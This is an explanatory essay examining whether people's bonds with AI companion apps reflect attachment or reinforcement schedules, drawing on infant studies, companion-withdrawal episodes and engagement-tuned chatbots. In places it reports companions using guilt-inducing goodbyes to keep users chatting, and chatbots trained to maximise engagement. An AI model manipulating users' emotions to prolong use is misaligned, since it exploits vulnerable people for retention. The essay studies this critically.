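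A deeper problem with treating crying as a test is that a learning theorist could also have expected the Baltimore result. Reinforcement theory doesn't have to predict that babies cry more when their mothers respond, because what a baby learns depends on which cries bring the mother. If she comes at the first whimper, she reinforces whimpering, but if she waits until the baby screams, she reinforces screaming. If she comes only sometimes, the partial-reinforcement extinction effect might make the screaming last longer.

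Later studies had conflicting results. Dutch researchers observed 25 mothers and babies every three weeks for nine months, and the apparent benefit of a quick response disappeared once they controlled for other likely causes of crying. Marinus van IJzendoorn and Frans Hubbard then studied 50 families, watching each at home for more than 20 hours. In *Are infant crying and maternal responsiveness … related to infant-mother attachment?* (2000), they reported that the number of crying bouts stayed about the same over the first 40 weeks, while the bouts became half as long. They also found that babies whose mothers ignored more bouts in the first nine weeks cried less often in the following nine, which fits the reinforcement account better than Bell and Ainsworth's.

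The best evidence of cause and effect comes from a trial that Dymphna van den Boom published in 1994. She recruited 100 irritable babies from low-income families and randomly chose half of the mothers for training in noticing and answering their babies' signals. Their babies cried less at nine months, and 62% were securely attached at 12 months, compared with 22% of the other babies. But the training covered play and soothing as well as crying, so the trial doesn't show that coming quickly to every cry caused the improvement. In a British study of 178 babies published in 2020, leaving young babies to "cry it out" made no detectable difference to attachment at 18 months.

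So the crying studies don't refute a reinforcement explanation, though Van den Boom's trial is evidence against the fear that responding to a baby must make it more demanding.

### Gewirtz's alternative

Gewirtz thought that psychologists could explain attachment without assuming an inner bond. A baby smiles, reaches or cries, and one particular adult usually responds. The adult's responses reinforce what the baby did, and the sight of that adult becomes a cue that doing it again will work. On this account, "attachment" means that one person's presence and behaviour have come to control another person's behaviour. The baby prefers its mother because other people haven't been part of this history of reinforcement.

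Gewirtz also had experimental support. In work published in 1991, he and Martha Peláez-Nogueras asked mothers leaving the room to respond to their babies in different ways. Babies protested more when their mothers responded to the protests, and less when their mothers responded to other behaviour. These protests are outward signs of separation distress, one of the four markers.

Other critics pointed out that the supposed signs of attachment were inconsistent. A baby who cried a lot at separation might not cling much, and might behave quite differently a few months later or in another room. Some of these critics proposed dropping the idea of a bond and studying only how caregiver and baby respond to each other. Alan Sroufe and Everett Waters set out this case to answer it in their 1977 paper *Attachment as an Organizational Construct*.

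They answered that different behaviours can serve the same purpose. A baby who wants to be near its mother may crawl to her one day and call to her the next, so counts of each behaviour will vary while the goal stays the same. Waters soon found some support for this. When he classified 50 babies by their overall pattern of attachment at 12 and 18 months, 48 were in the same category both times, although their individual behaviours had changed a lot. Later studies found much less stability, so his result is less decisive than it once looked.

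Gewirtz is probably right that caregivers shape how babies express attachment. But his account doesn't easily explain why Harlow's monkeys grew calm enough to approach a terrifying toy, since nobody had rewarded them for doing so. It also doesn't easily explain why a cloth figure that never responded to anything gained so much control over their behaviour, unless we count its softness as a response.

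The two accounts lead to different predictions about what would happen if an app replaced someone's AI companion with a new character that was just as warm. If the old companion's replies were merely reinforcers, the change in cues might put the user off briefly, but the user should settle down as the kind words kept coming. A user who was attached to the old character should go on missing it.

### What inconsistent care does

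Ainsworth's best-known method, the Strange Situation, takes about 20 minutes. A parent twice leaves a one-year-old in an unfamiliar room and comes back. Securely attached babies may cry, but they greet the parent, settle and start playing again. Anxious-avoidant babies largely ignore the parent's return. Anxious-resistant babies both cling to the parent and push away, and find it hard to settle even when held.

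According to Ainsworth (1979), mothers of securely attached babies had responded more sensitively throughout the first year than mothers of babies in either anxious group. She suggested that this responsiveness lets a baby form expectations about what its mother will do. Attachment theorists link the resistant pattern in particular to inconsistent care, which leaves a baby unable to predict whether it will be comforted.

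Sensitive care is modestly linked to secure attachment. In 1997, Marianne De Wolff and van IJzendoorn combined the available studies and found a correlation of 0.24, so sensitivity accounted for about 6% of the variation in security (0.24² ≈ 0.06). There is less evidence about inconsistent care, partly because few babies show resistant attachment.

A baby with resistant attachment behaves a little like an animal on an intermittent reinforcement schedule. It tries harder and for longer than a baby who expects to succeed. But it also explores less, and it often gets little relief when its parent picks it up, whereas a hungry pigeon that finally gets its grain eats it. A reinforcement schedule can explain the baby's extra effort, but it doesn't explain why being picked up often fails to soothe it.

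If the same holds for adults and chatbots, people whose companion was warm only some of the time would check on it more, ask for more reassurance and feel less reassured. People could also become attached to a reliably warm companion, but more calmly. Both groups might use the app a great deal, so a company could not distinguish them by retention.

### Kindness mixed with harm

Several experiments have found that young animals can become more attached to a figure that sometimes hurts them. In the 1950s Alan Fisher raised some puppies that he always treated kindly, some that he punished for approaching, and some that he treated both ways. The puppies treated both ways were later the most dependent on people. In 1963 Leonard Rosenblum and Harlow gave infant monkeys a cloth mother that sometimes blasted them with compressed air. These monkeys spent more time on it than other monkeys spent on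 a cloth mother that never blasted them. Similarly, Regina Sullivan and colleagues found that very young rats learned to approach a smell that came with a mild shock, while slightly older rats learned to avoid it.

In the monkey experiment, the soft cloth was always there and only the punishment was intermittent, so the result is not good evidence for the power of intermittent reward. Bowlby's theory offers a simpler explanation. Fear activates the attachment system, and a frightened monkey runs to its mother even when she caused the fear, because it has nobody else to run to. The rat findings also suggest a biological cause, since an animal that needs its mother to survive would die if it learned to avoid her.

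Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed that something similar happens to adults in abusive relationships, and called it traumatic bonding. In their theory, a strong attachment forms when one partner has much more power than the other and alternates between abuse and kindness. They tested it in 1993 with 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, 50 of whom had been physically abused and 25 emotionally abused. Six months later, the women's attachment to their former partners had fallen by only about 27%. The total amount of abuse, how intermittent it had been and the imbalance of power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at that point.

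That is a large effect for a psychological study. But the 55% is for all three factors combined, so we can't tell how much intermittency matters by itself. All of the women had left, and they described the relationship from memory, which their remaining feelings may have coloured. We also can't tell from the study how much of the attachment was due to abuse, since many people still miss a kind former partner after six months.

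Traumatic bonding combines unpredictable kindness with fear, but the slot-machine comparison includes only the unpredictability. Dutton and Painter studied people who had been in danger, and most chatbot users are not in danger. A companion character that switched between cruelty and tenderness would be a closer parallel, but the apps described earlier are warm nearly all the time.

### Instructions and beliefs

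People also differ from pigeons in that they can follow instructions, including ones they give themselves. On a fixed-interval schedule, like the one behind daily log-in rewards, a pigeon typically pauses after eating and then pecks faster and faster. Human adults seldom do this. Some press at a steady, rapid rate, and others wait and press once or twice at the end of the interval.

Fergus Lowe thought adults respond differently from animals because they use language to work out a rule, such as "count to thirty and then press", and follow it. In the 1980s Lowe, Richard Bentall and Alan Beasty tested this by giving children of different ages fixed-interval schedules. Babies who couldn't yet talk responded much as animals do. Children over about five behaved like adults, and those aged two and a half to four fell in between. This fits Lowe's explanation, although older children differ from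 babies in many ways besides language.

Charles Catania, Byron Matthews and Eliot Shimoff showed in 1982 that what people say to themselves can override the different effects of ratio and interval schedules. Students earned points by pressing two buttons, one on a random-ratio schedule and one on a random-interval schedule. They also periodically wrote down guesses about the best way to press. The experimenters awarded points for these guesses to steer some students towards writing "press slowly" for the ratio button and "press fast" for the interval button. The students generally pressed the way they wrote, although this earned them fewer points on the ratio button and almost no extra points on the interval button. They followed what they wrote less reliably when the experimenters told them what to write.

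Following a rule can also make people slow to notice that a schedule has changed. In a 1986 study, Steven Hayes and colleagues told students how fast to press, and concluded that the instructions worked partly by limiting what the students found out. A student who always presses fast never discovers that pressing slowly would be rewarded. The students also seemed to follow instructions because people generally approve of those who do.

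These experiments used buttons and points, which matter far less to people than love, but they still make it risky to apply pigeon results to companion AI. A user who gets a cold reply can attribute it to a bug, a content filter or hurt feelings, and will probably respond differently in each case. Someone who believes that a companion gets lonely may keep visiting long after they stop enjoying it. Beliefs can also end a habit quickly. A pigeon gives up only after many unrewarded pecks, but a person who reads that an app has closed for good may never open it again, even if they still miss the companion.

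### Do people attach to AI companions?

Julian De Freitas, the business-school researcher who studied chatbots' replies to goodbyes, thinks attachment theory explains companion AI well. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises his working paper of May 2026, in which he argues that people who use AI companions show evidence of all four markers of attachment. In a study of 14 Replika users, for example, people stayed close to the chatbot by making it part of lunch or bedtime, possibly for hours. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone they knew except a family member. People who used a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships.

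De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", partly because they offer instant access, steady affirmation and very little risk of rejection. If this is right, companions are compelling because they are reliable, whereas the slot-machine comparison implies that unpredictability makes them compelling. He treats inconsistency as a way for attachment to go wrong, for instance when an update suddenly changes how a companion responds. He doesn't consider the bond itself harmful, and Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, quotes him as saying that it can provide security and make people more resilient.

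Companions act as if they have feelings, so users may come to feel responsible for them, as a parent does for a child. This sense of responsibility, which infant attachment leaves out, could explain why a guilt-inducing goodbye works. A user who stays to avoid hurting the companion isn't necessarily staying out of affection, and might even find the extra conversation a chore.

Shu and colleagues are more cautious about the nature of this bond. They define human-AI attachment as one-way and treat it as a special case of the feelings people have for celebrities and fictional characters, with the difference that the AI replies. They also suggest that people attach to the system and its responsiveness rather than to a specific individual. If so, this bond does not fit the usual definition of attachment, in which the particular figure matters. But some users grieve when their companion changes,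 which suggests that the particular companion matters at least to them.

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues came to a more sceptical conclusion in their 2026 review. They examined what researchers had measured when they used words like "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction". They looked for the four functions in the table above as evidence of attachment, and for loss of control, use that crowded out the rest of life, and continued use despite real harm as signs of problematic use. They also separated robots, scripted chatbots and newer systems that generate their own replies, since a robot pet and a conversational character may affect people quite differently.

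The review covers 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, from a search of work published or posted between 2010 and 2025. Dolan reports that the team found people form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, for example, 90% of the surveyed students who used Replika said they were lonely, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is good evidence that the chatbot comforted them, but not that it helped them face the world or that no other chatbot could have taken its place.

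The review also has weaknesses. The detailed records of the original database search no longer exist, so the team checked each source against published records. They dropped two, added one they had missed, and call the final set non-exhaustive. A different search might have found stronger studies. A lack of convincing evidence for attachment also isn't evidence that people don't form it.

De Freitas and the reviewers may disagree more about standards than about facts. Interviews with 14 people can show that some users describe their companion as a safe haven, but not how common this is or whether the same people would pass a stricter test. De Freitas is probably right about some devoted users, but that doesn't mean attachment is the normal result of using a companion app.

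Better questionnaires would help researchers distinguish attachment from conditioned behaviour. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, a 2025 paper by Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University, offers one way to measure people's emotional tendencies towards AI. Many other researchers have borrowed their questions from scales for smartphone or social media addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some measures of AI dependence may confuse emotional with functional dependence. On such a scale, someone who can't write a report without ChatGPT could score the same as someone who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it.

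*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another 2026 review, describes a paper that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. Any study that uses this definition will find that addicted people are attached, because attachment is part of the definition.

Conversations provide more direct evidence, but they show some markers of attachment better than others. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classified signs of dependence in 72 transcripts of companion conversations. Seeking comfort from the AI was among the most common, which suggests that companions are often a safe haven. Distress about the bond appeared in only two transcripts, 27 times in total. One user wrote, "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore." The transcripts are a poor measure of separation distress, however, because the users were talking to their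 companions at the time.

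## Does attachment to companion AI form and end as a variable schedule predicts?

Separation distress is easiest to measure when people are about to lose a chatbot or have just lost one. Researchers have studied it by giving volunteers a chatbot for a month and then ending the conversations, and by reading what users posted after companies changed or closed their companions. In the largest month-long trial, signs of attachment grew even though the chatbot's warmth was held constant, so they don't seem to require a variable-ratio schedule. Users expressed a lot of grief in their posts after closures. But almost nobody has measured how long people keep writing to a companion that has stopped responding warmly, which is what a reward schedule should affect most.

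### A month at one level of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About nine in ten reached the last session. Another 1,506 people had a single session and were due to answer a follow-up survey about a month later.

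The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to a language model's internal activity while the model writes. If h is the normal activity in one layer of the model and v is the steering vector, the model carries on from

h + λv

where λ sets the strength. At λ = 1, the model (Meta's Llama 3.1) joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Each person got one of five settings, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and kept it for the whole month.

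Users couldn't easily override the chatbot's setting by asking it to behave differently. In simulated tests at even stronger settings, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted the steered model's manner by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Models given only written instructions to be warm or cold shifted by about four points.

After the first session, people rated the friendly chatbots (settings 0.5 and 1) 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly chatbots less engaging and the distant ones more engaging, at about the same pace.

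Signs of attachment didn't fade in the same way. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, this separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the friendly chatbots, and it rose faster with them over the weeks. At the end, people who had talked to a friendly chatbot also rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship, after adjustment for their initial answers. A single session had no clear effect of this kind a month later.

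Both effects were largest at the moderate setting of 0.5. Too much affection seems to have put people off, which we might not expect if it worked like food for a hungry pigeon. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model came out at about 0.28, between the neutral setting and the one that people bonded with most.

Over the month, 23% of participants seemed to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and 45% seemed to both want and like it more. The researchers based this on the direction of each person's ratings, using likeability and engagement to measure liking and the Friday sadness rating to measure wanting.

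Warmth explains only a small part of that 23%, because the pattern was only about 4 percentage points more common with friendly chatbots than with distant ones. The measure of wanting is also loose. Any trend counted, however slight. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and feeling sad that something is ending isn't quite the same as seeking it out.

As a stricter test, the researchers told participants after the final session that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had only one session. People with the most distant chatbot also said goodbye fairly often, so some participants probably did so out of politeness or curiosity.

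Friendly chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, give or take 0.05) or on loneliness and social connection, so people can apparently miss a chatbot that has done them no lasting good. Friendly chatbots did lift people's mood a little more after each conversation, though less as the month went on.

### What the trial says about schedules

Nobody in this trial received warmth on a programmed variable schedule. At the 0.5 setting, the chatbot had the same steering in every reply, which is about as close to continuous reinforcement as a conversation can get. People can therefore feel sadder at parting or want more AI companionship without unpredictable affection.

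Unpredictable warmth might still make these feelings stronger. The trial had no group that got the same warmth unpredictably, so we can't tell whether such a group would have become more or less attached. The replies also varied in wording and quality, and a few probably moved people more than the rest. The friendly chatbots became less appealing over time. If people tire of steady friendliness, occasional friendliness might stay appealing for longer, which would fit the slot-machine view.

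The trial also can't show that warmth is a reinforcer in the strict sense, because participants came back for other reasons. They earned £12 an hour, with bonuses for finishing each week, and the researchers set the timetable. A trial of reinforcement would have to let participants choose whether to return.

A study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gave people a little more freedom over how long they talked. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

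Heavier users ended the month with higher scores for emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. This held after adjusting for their earlier scores. But people chose how much to talk, so dependence could just as easily have caused heavy use as resulted from it. Dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The random assignment should be better evidence, but two versions of the paper describe its effects differently. The March 2025 version reports that people who used either voice were less dependent than people who used text, after adjustment for time spent talking. In the abstract on the Media Lab's website, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The adjustment may partly explain the difference, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked, and adjusting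 for something the treatment changed can create differences that aren't really there.

The results for the engaging voice are weak evidence that warmth can reinforce use. People talked to it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice, and neither version of the paper reports that the engaging voice made people more dependent. If both findings are right, a warmer manner can increase use without deepening the bond. But the instructions for the engaging voice also changed what the chatbot talked about, and the study had no group without a chatbot.

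### How quickly a bond forms

Bonds with chatbots seem to form over a week or more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial that assigned people either to chat with Replika or to do something else, cites earlier research in which relationships took about a week of regular use to form. That fits the British trial, where people had settled by the end of the first week on whether the chatbot seemed more like a tool or a friend.

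*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had AI companions while they talked to a generic "Study Bot" for a month. From the third week, their responses to the bot resembled their responses to their own companions. Their feelings about their own companions also strongly predicted how they saw the bot. These results fit a little poorly with the attachment account, in which the particular figure matters. However, participants still had their original companions, and people can grow fond of a new friend without being willing to replace an old one.

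Among the 439 people who answered the second survey in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), those who had been using a chatbot for companionship at the first survey tended to still be doing so. Every account of companion AI predicts this as long as the warm replies keep coming, but their predictions differ for when the replies stop.

### What should happen when the affection stops

Suppose a companion suddenly becomes polite but indifferent. It still answers the user's messages, but it never says anything affectionate again.

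| Account | Writing to the companion | Feelings | An equally warm replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit built by occasional warmth | Continues for a long time before it fades | Frustration, perhaps building slowly | Should satisfy the user |
| A habit built by constant warmth | May rise briefly, then fades quickly | Frustration almost at once | Should satisfy the user |
| Attachment | Includes protests and attempts to get the old companion back | Grief, which may outlast any use of the app | Should not satisfy the user, at least at first |

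Neither anger nor a drop in use is enough to distinguish these accounts. Rats also become frustrated when expected food fails to appear, and people can miss a companion they no longer write to.

How long someone keeps sending messages without a warm reply also matters. Under the earlier rule, a run of failures signals a change once its probability drops below 1%. If one reply in four used to be warm, that takes 17 indifferent replies in a row (0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.0075). Someone who sends 40 messages a day would reach that point within the first day. For the same rule to explain a month of fruitless messages, about 1,200 in all, warm replies must have been as rare as one in 260.

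Companions are warm far more often than that, which suggests that intermittent warmth by itself would add hours or days of use rather than months, unless the warmth had been very rare. This isn't a firm limit, because animals often keep responding after they have had enough evidence to stop, and frustration theory gives another reason for persistence.

Real app closures are also poor tests of extinction. An experimenter studying extinction stops the food but leaves the lever in the box, whereas a company that shuts down an app also removes the user's means of responding.

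### Replika in February 2023

Replika came closest to a case where users could still do what had been rewarded, but the reward had stopped. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. People could still make advances, but companions that had once responded in kind now said, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

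*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, the number of posts rose from about 93 a day to 374. Positive posts rose from roughly 24 a day to 60, and negative posts from 23 to 141. The total number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 before the update (0.13% of posts in that period) to 63 after it (0.65%).

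The same forums showed no such change in February 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the reaction. Much of the sadness was about the companion itself. The researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them, users linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40, to its loss.

The posts look more like protest and grief than a habit fading. But users wrote them to each other, and plotting an extinction curve would require the messages they sent to their companions. A user who posted angrily every day might have stopped talking to Replika in the first hour. Negative posts stayed unusually common for nearly a month, but we don't know how long the reaction lasted because the data end on 28 February, 25 days after the change.

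The same paper includes surveys and experiments that distinguish a little better between losing a reward and losing a companion. In one survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for good. They expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing their favourite app, but they expected to mourn Replika more than the app and less than a pet.

In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and caused it to reject attempts to spend time together. Mourning averaged 51 points out of 100 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. When users could go back to the old version, mourning over the cold companion fell to 39. Both accounts predict this drop, because the old version was a source of affection as well as a familiar figure.

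The results of a follow-up with 302 users are harder to explain by rewards alone. Some users imagined that an update had made their companion better at understanding language. Others imagined that it could now talk to over 8,000 other people at the same time and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them. Mourning averaged 40 points in the second scenario, compared with 21 for better language skills and 14 for no change, even though nothing in that scenario made the companion less affectionate towards the user. Users seemed to care what the affection meant as well as whether they received it.

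*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes an explanation for reactions like these. People may learn which features make a companion recognisable, and experience an update as a loss when it changes several of them at once. This could explain why users don't complain about some updates. But De Freitas and colleagues tested only reactions to imagined updates, and people are often poor judges of how they would feel.

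### Soulmate and GPT-4o

Around the time the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of its users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them found the loss emotionally complicated, and that they often described it as a real or metaphorical death. Many tried to rebuild their companion on another platform.

People who rebuild a lost companion may be looking for another source of kind words, just as a pigeon might try a different key. They may also be attached to that particular character, since any warm chatbot could have given them kind words without the work of recreating it. Banks found that whether people tried to rebuild depended on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it belonged to the app grieved for an irreversible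 death.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is a better test of whether users will accept a replacement. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. These users still had a chatbot that answered every message in the same app, but many wanted GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored it as an option within days. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of a model that felt like a friend.

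Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user had named a companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai found few posts about moving to another service, perhaps because users like this one didn't believe their companion could move.

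Some of the anger had little to do with attachment or lost rewards. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to make demands about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. People often resist when someone takes away an option, even one they hardly used, so protest is weaker evidence of attachment than it first appears.

A reinforcement account could also explain the complaints if GPT-5 was less warm. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, and users called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims by comparing generations of GPT models, and concluded that empathy was not what changed. If that is right, users missed something other than the amount of empathy, such as a familiar style or a shared history.

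### Many losses, and the people who report them

Do and colleagues collected 30 cases in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion, from February 2023 to May 2026. In 11 of them, the company withdrew a service, character or model. In others, it only limited what users could do. Chai, for example, experimented with hiding conversations more than 14 days old. Users objected, although hiding old messages does not obviously make new ones less affectionate.

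For 19 of the cases, the researchers compared Reddit posts from the 90 days before the change with posts from the 14 days after it. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several reactions, including suicidal expression and loneliness, were stronger when the change cut off the ways people kept up the relationship.

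This is the broadest evidence so far, but the way the researchers chose their cases favours strong reactions. They included a change only if it removed the companion altogether or there was a record of users reacting badly to it. Two weeks is also too short to tell a brief outburst from lasting grief.

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of dependence on AI companions and the loss of those companions. People reported crying, insomnia, anxiety and a sense of talking to a stranger. Some copied their chat histories and wrote instructions to recreate the old character, and some relapsed after trying to quit. Others deleted the app, avoided all chatbots or spent more time with people.

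Such different reactions don't fit one simple rule. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe earlier research in which people tended to attempt repairs when they thought the companion was recoverable and to move towards acceptance when they thought it was gone for good. Beliefs similarly affect how people respond to reward schedules. A person's reaction may depend more on what they think has happened to the companion than on how often it used to respond kindly.

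The review's evidence is mostly interviews, surveys and online posts, and none of it can establish cause and effect. The reports of depression and withdrawal are largely users' own descriptions, not clinical diagnoses. The search also excluded papers that were not free to read.

Nearly all of this research depends on people who chose to speak up. De Freitas and colleagues analyzed Reddit posts from 3,784 users and put Replika's active users at 2.5 million, so about 0.15% of users supplied the data. Lai analyzed posts from only 381 accounts. People who cared little and switched to another app, or who were too upset to write, probably didn't post. These studies show that some people grieve for AI companions, sometimes severely, but they can't show how common such grief is.

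One survey in the review covers a broader group of 7,027 people in four countries. About half of social chatbot users said they missed the chatbot after several days without it, compared with 35% of the sample overall. This suggests mild separation distress is fairly common. But people also miss their phones, and the question doesn't show whether users would have been just as satisfied with another chatbot.

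### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to have varied when a companion is warm while keeping the total warmth the same, though a few have varied something similar.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a working paper De Freitas co-wrote, reports an experiment in which people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. The researchers varied how it replied when each person tried to leave. Because each person said goodbye only once, the experiment can test the effect of a single reply but not of a schedule.

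In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked for a month to a chatbot called Day, which the researchers switched between two conversational strategies three times. Most participants experienced both strategies, and they talked to Day for about five times as long as the study required. However, the switches happened on set dates regardless of what the user wrote, and the strategies weren't warm and cold versions of the same companion.

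Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly. The warning helped strongly attached people most. The result suggests that the way a company ends a relationship affects how much the ending hurts, but it doesn't show whether the earlier pattern of affection matters.

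### The missing experiment

A direct test would give people equal amounts of warmth in different patterns and then take the warmth away. Steering vectors make this practical, because software could change λ from one reply to the next. They also seem able to change warmth without changing usefulness. In the British trial, people's helpfulness ratings for the friendly and distant chatbots differed by only 0.22 points out of 100.

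Researchers could link participants in groups of three, much as Ferster and Skinner linked their pigeons in pairs.

| Participant | Pattern of warmth | What writing faster gains |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Each reply has a one-in-four chance of λ = 0.5, and is otherwise at 0 | More warm replies |
| Steady | Every reply is at λ = 0.125 | More mildly warm replies |
| Yoked | Warm replies become available at the moments when the random participant earned them | Almost nothing |

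The average strength is the same for the random and steady participants, since a quarter of 0.5 is 0.125. To make the daily totals equal too, the random participant would start a day ahead, and the software would spread that participant's daily total evenly over the number of replies the steady participant usually gets. It would replay the warm replies to the yoked participant after the same number of minutes of chatting, each in answer to the next message.

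Equalizing total warmth creates a problem, because a reply at λ = 0.125 might not feel warm at all. If the random group became more attached, the cause might be the strength of the warm replies rather than their unpredictability. The experiment therefore needs a fourth group that gets λ = 0.5 on every reply. If the random group kept writing for longer than both steady groups after the warmth stopped, neither the total warmth nor the strength of the warm replies could easily explain the difference.

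For two months, participants would use the companion whenever they wanted. The researchers would pay them for answering surveys but not for chatting, so that returning was a free choice. Every companion would then switch to λ = 0 for a month. The researchers would count messages to the companion, both as a total and as a share of each person's earlier rate, since persistence can look different on the two measures. They would also ask participants how sad they were and whom they turned to after bad news. Two weeks into that month, half of each group would get the chance to talk to a new character as warm as the old one had been.

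The slot-machine account predicts that the random group will write faster than the yoked group while the warmth lasts. After it ends, both groups should keep writing for longer than the steady groups, because both received warmth only some of the time. Momentum theory instead predicts that the people who got full warmth on every reply will persist longest, at least when persistence is measured as a share of their earlier rate. If attachment matters more than the schedule, distress should depend on how close people had become to the companion, and the new character should do little to relieve it.

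Perhaps the most interesting result would be that the random group kept writing longest but was no sadder than the others. Unpredictable warmth would then affect use but not attachment.

If warm replies are as common as one in four, the difference in persistence might last less than a day. The researchers would need to look at individual messages as well as weekly totals, or make warm replies rarer. If one reply in 20 is warm, a run of indifferent replies has to reach 90 before its probability falls below 1%.

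Each group would also need about 400 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Kirk and colleagues had about that many at each setting, so an experiment with four groups is feasible. The experiment might need more people if only a minority became attached, or if many stopped using the companion before the warmth ended.

How people interpret the replies could still spoil the comparison. An affectionate reply to a question about boiling pasta may seem odd, and someone whose companion is only occasionally warm may decide it is moody or broken. The researchers should therefore ask participants what they thought was happening.

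Taking affection away could also hurt participants, since suicidal expression rose after real disruptions. The researchers could exclude anyone with an existing AI companion or a recent crisis, let participants stop at any time, and restore the warm version at the end. They would have to warn participants that the companion might change. The warning would probably make the loss easier to bear, so the experiment might underestimate the grief that follows a sudden update.

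Companies may already have records that could answer part of this question. If Replika's logs from February 2023 survive, they should show how reliably each user had received erotic replies before these stopped, and how many messages the user sent afterward. Replika could then check whether users whose companions had sometimes refused them kept trying for longer. Those users might also differ in other ways, so the comparison couldn't replace an experiment.

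## How are chat models trained on engagement, and what did the training change?

Companies can test chatbots on far more people than academic researchers can, and a few have published the results of tuning their chatbots to users' behaviour. None of them set out to study schedules of reinforcement, but their results roughly show the effect of the tuning. At Meta and OpenAI, replies became warmer or more agreeable, and no company reported that tuning made a chatbot withhold affection.

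Most of the evidence comes from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to either a new version or the old one. The gains are relative, so if 10% of new users are still active after thirty days, a 30% gain in retention raises that to 13%.

### Chai's choice of four drafts

Chai runs an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Its engineers wanted to train a reward model without paying people to compare replies, so they took their labels from what users did. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) counted a reply as good if the user kept writing after it, or if the user didn't press the button for a new reply. They also tried using the star ratings that users sometimes gave as labels.

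They trained a small reward model to predict these labels from the recent conversation. The chatbot, which they had already trained on novels, stayed the same. It wrote four drafts of each reply, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring draft.

Choosing among drafts can make good replies much more regular. Suppose a chatbot writes four drafts of each reply, each draft has a 50% chance of being warm, and the reward model always prefers a warm one. The user then gets a cold reply only when all four drafts are cold, so the share of warm replies rises from 50% to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Under the earlier 1% rule, a user would suspect a change after two cold replies in a row, instead of the seven needed without this selection. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure warmth, so the example only shows what would happen if warm replies were the ones that kept people writing.

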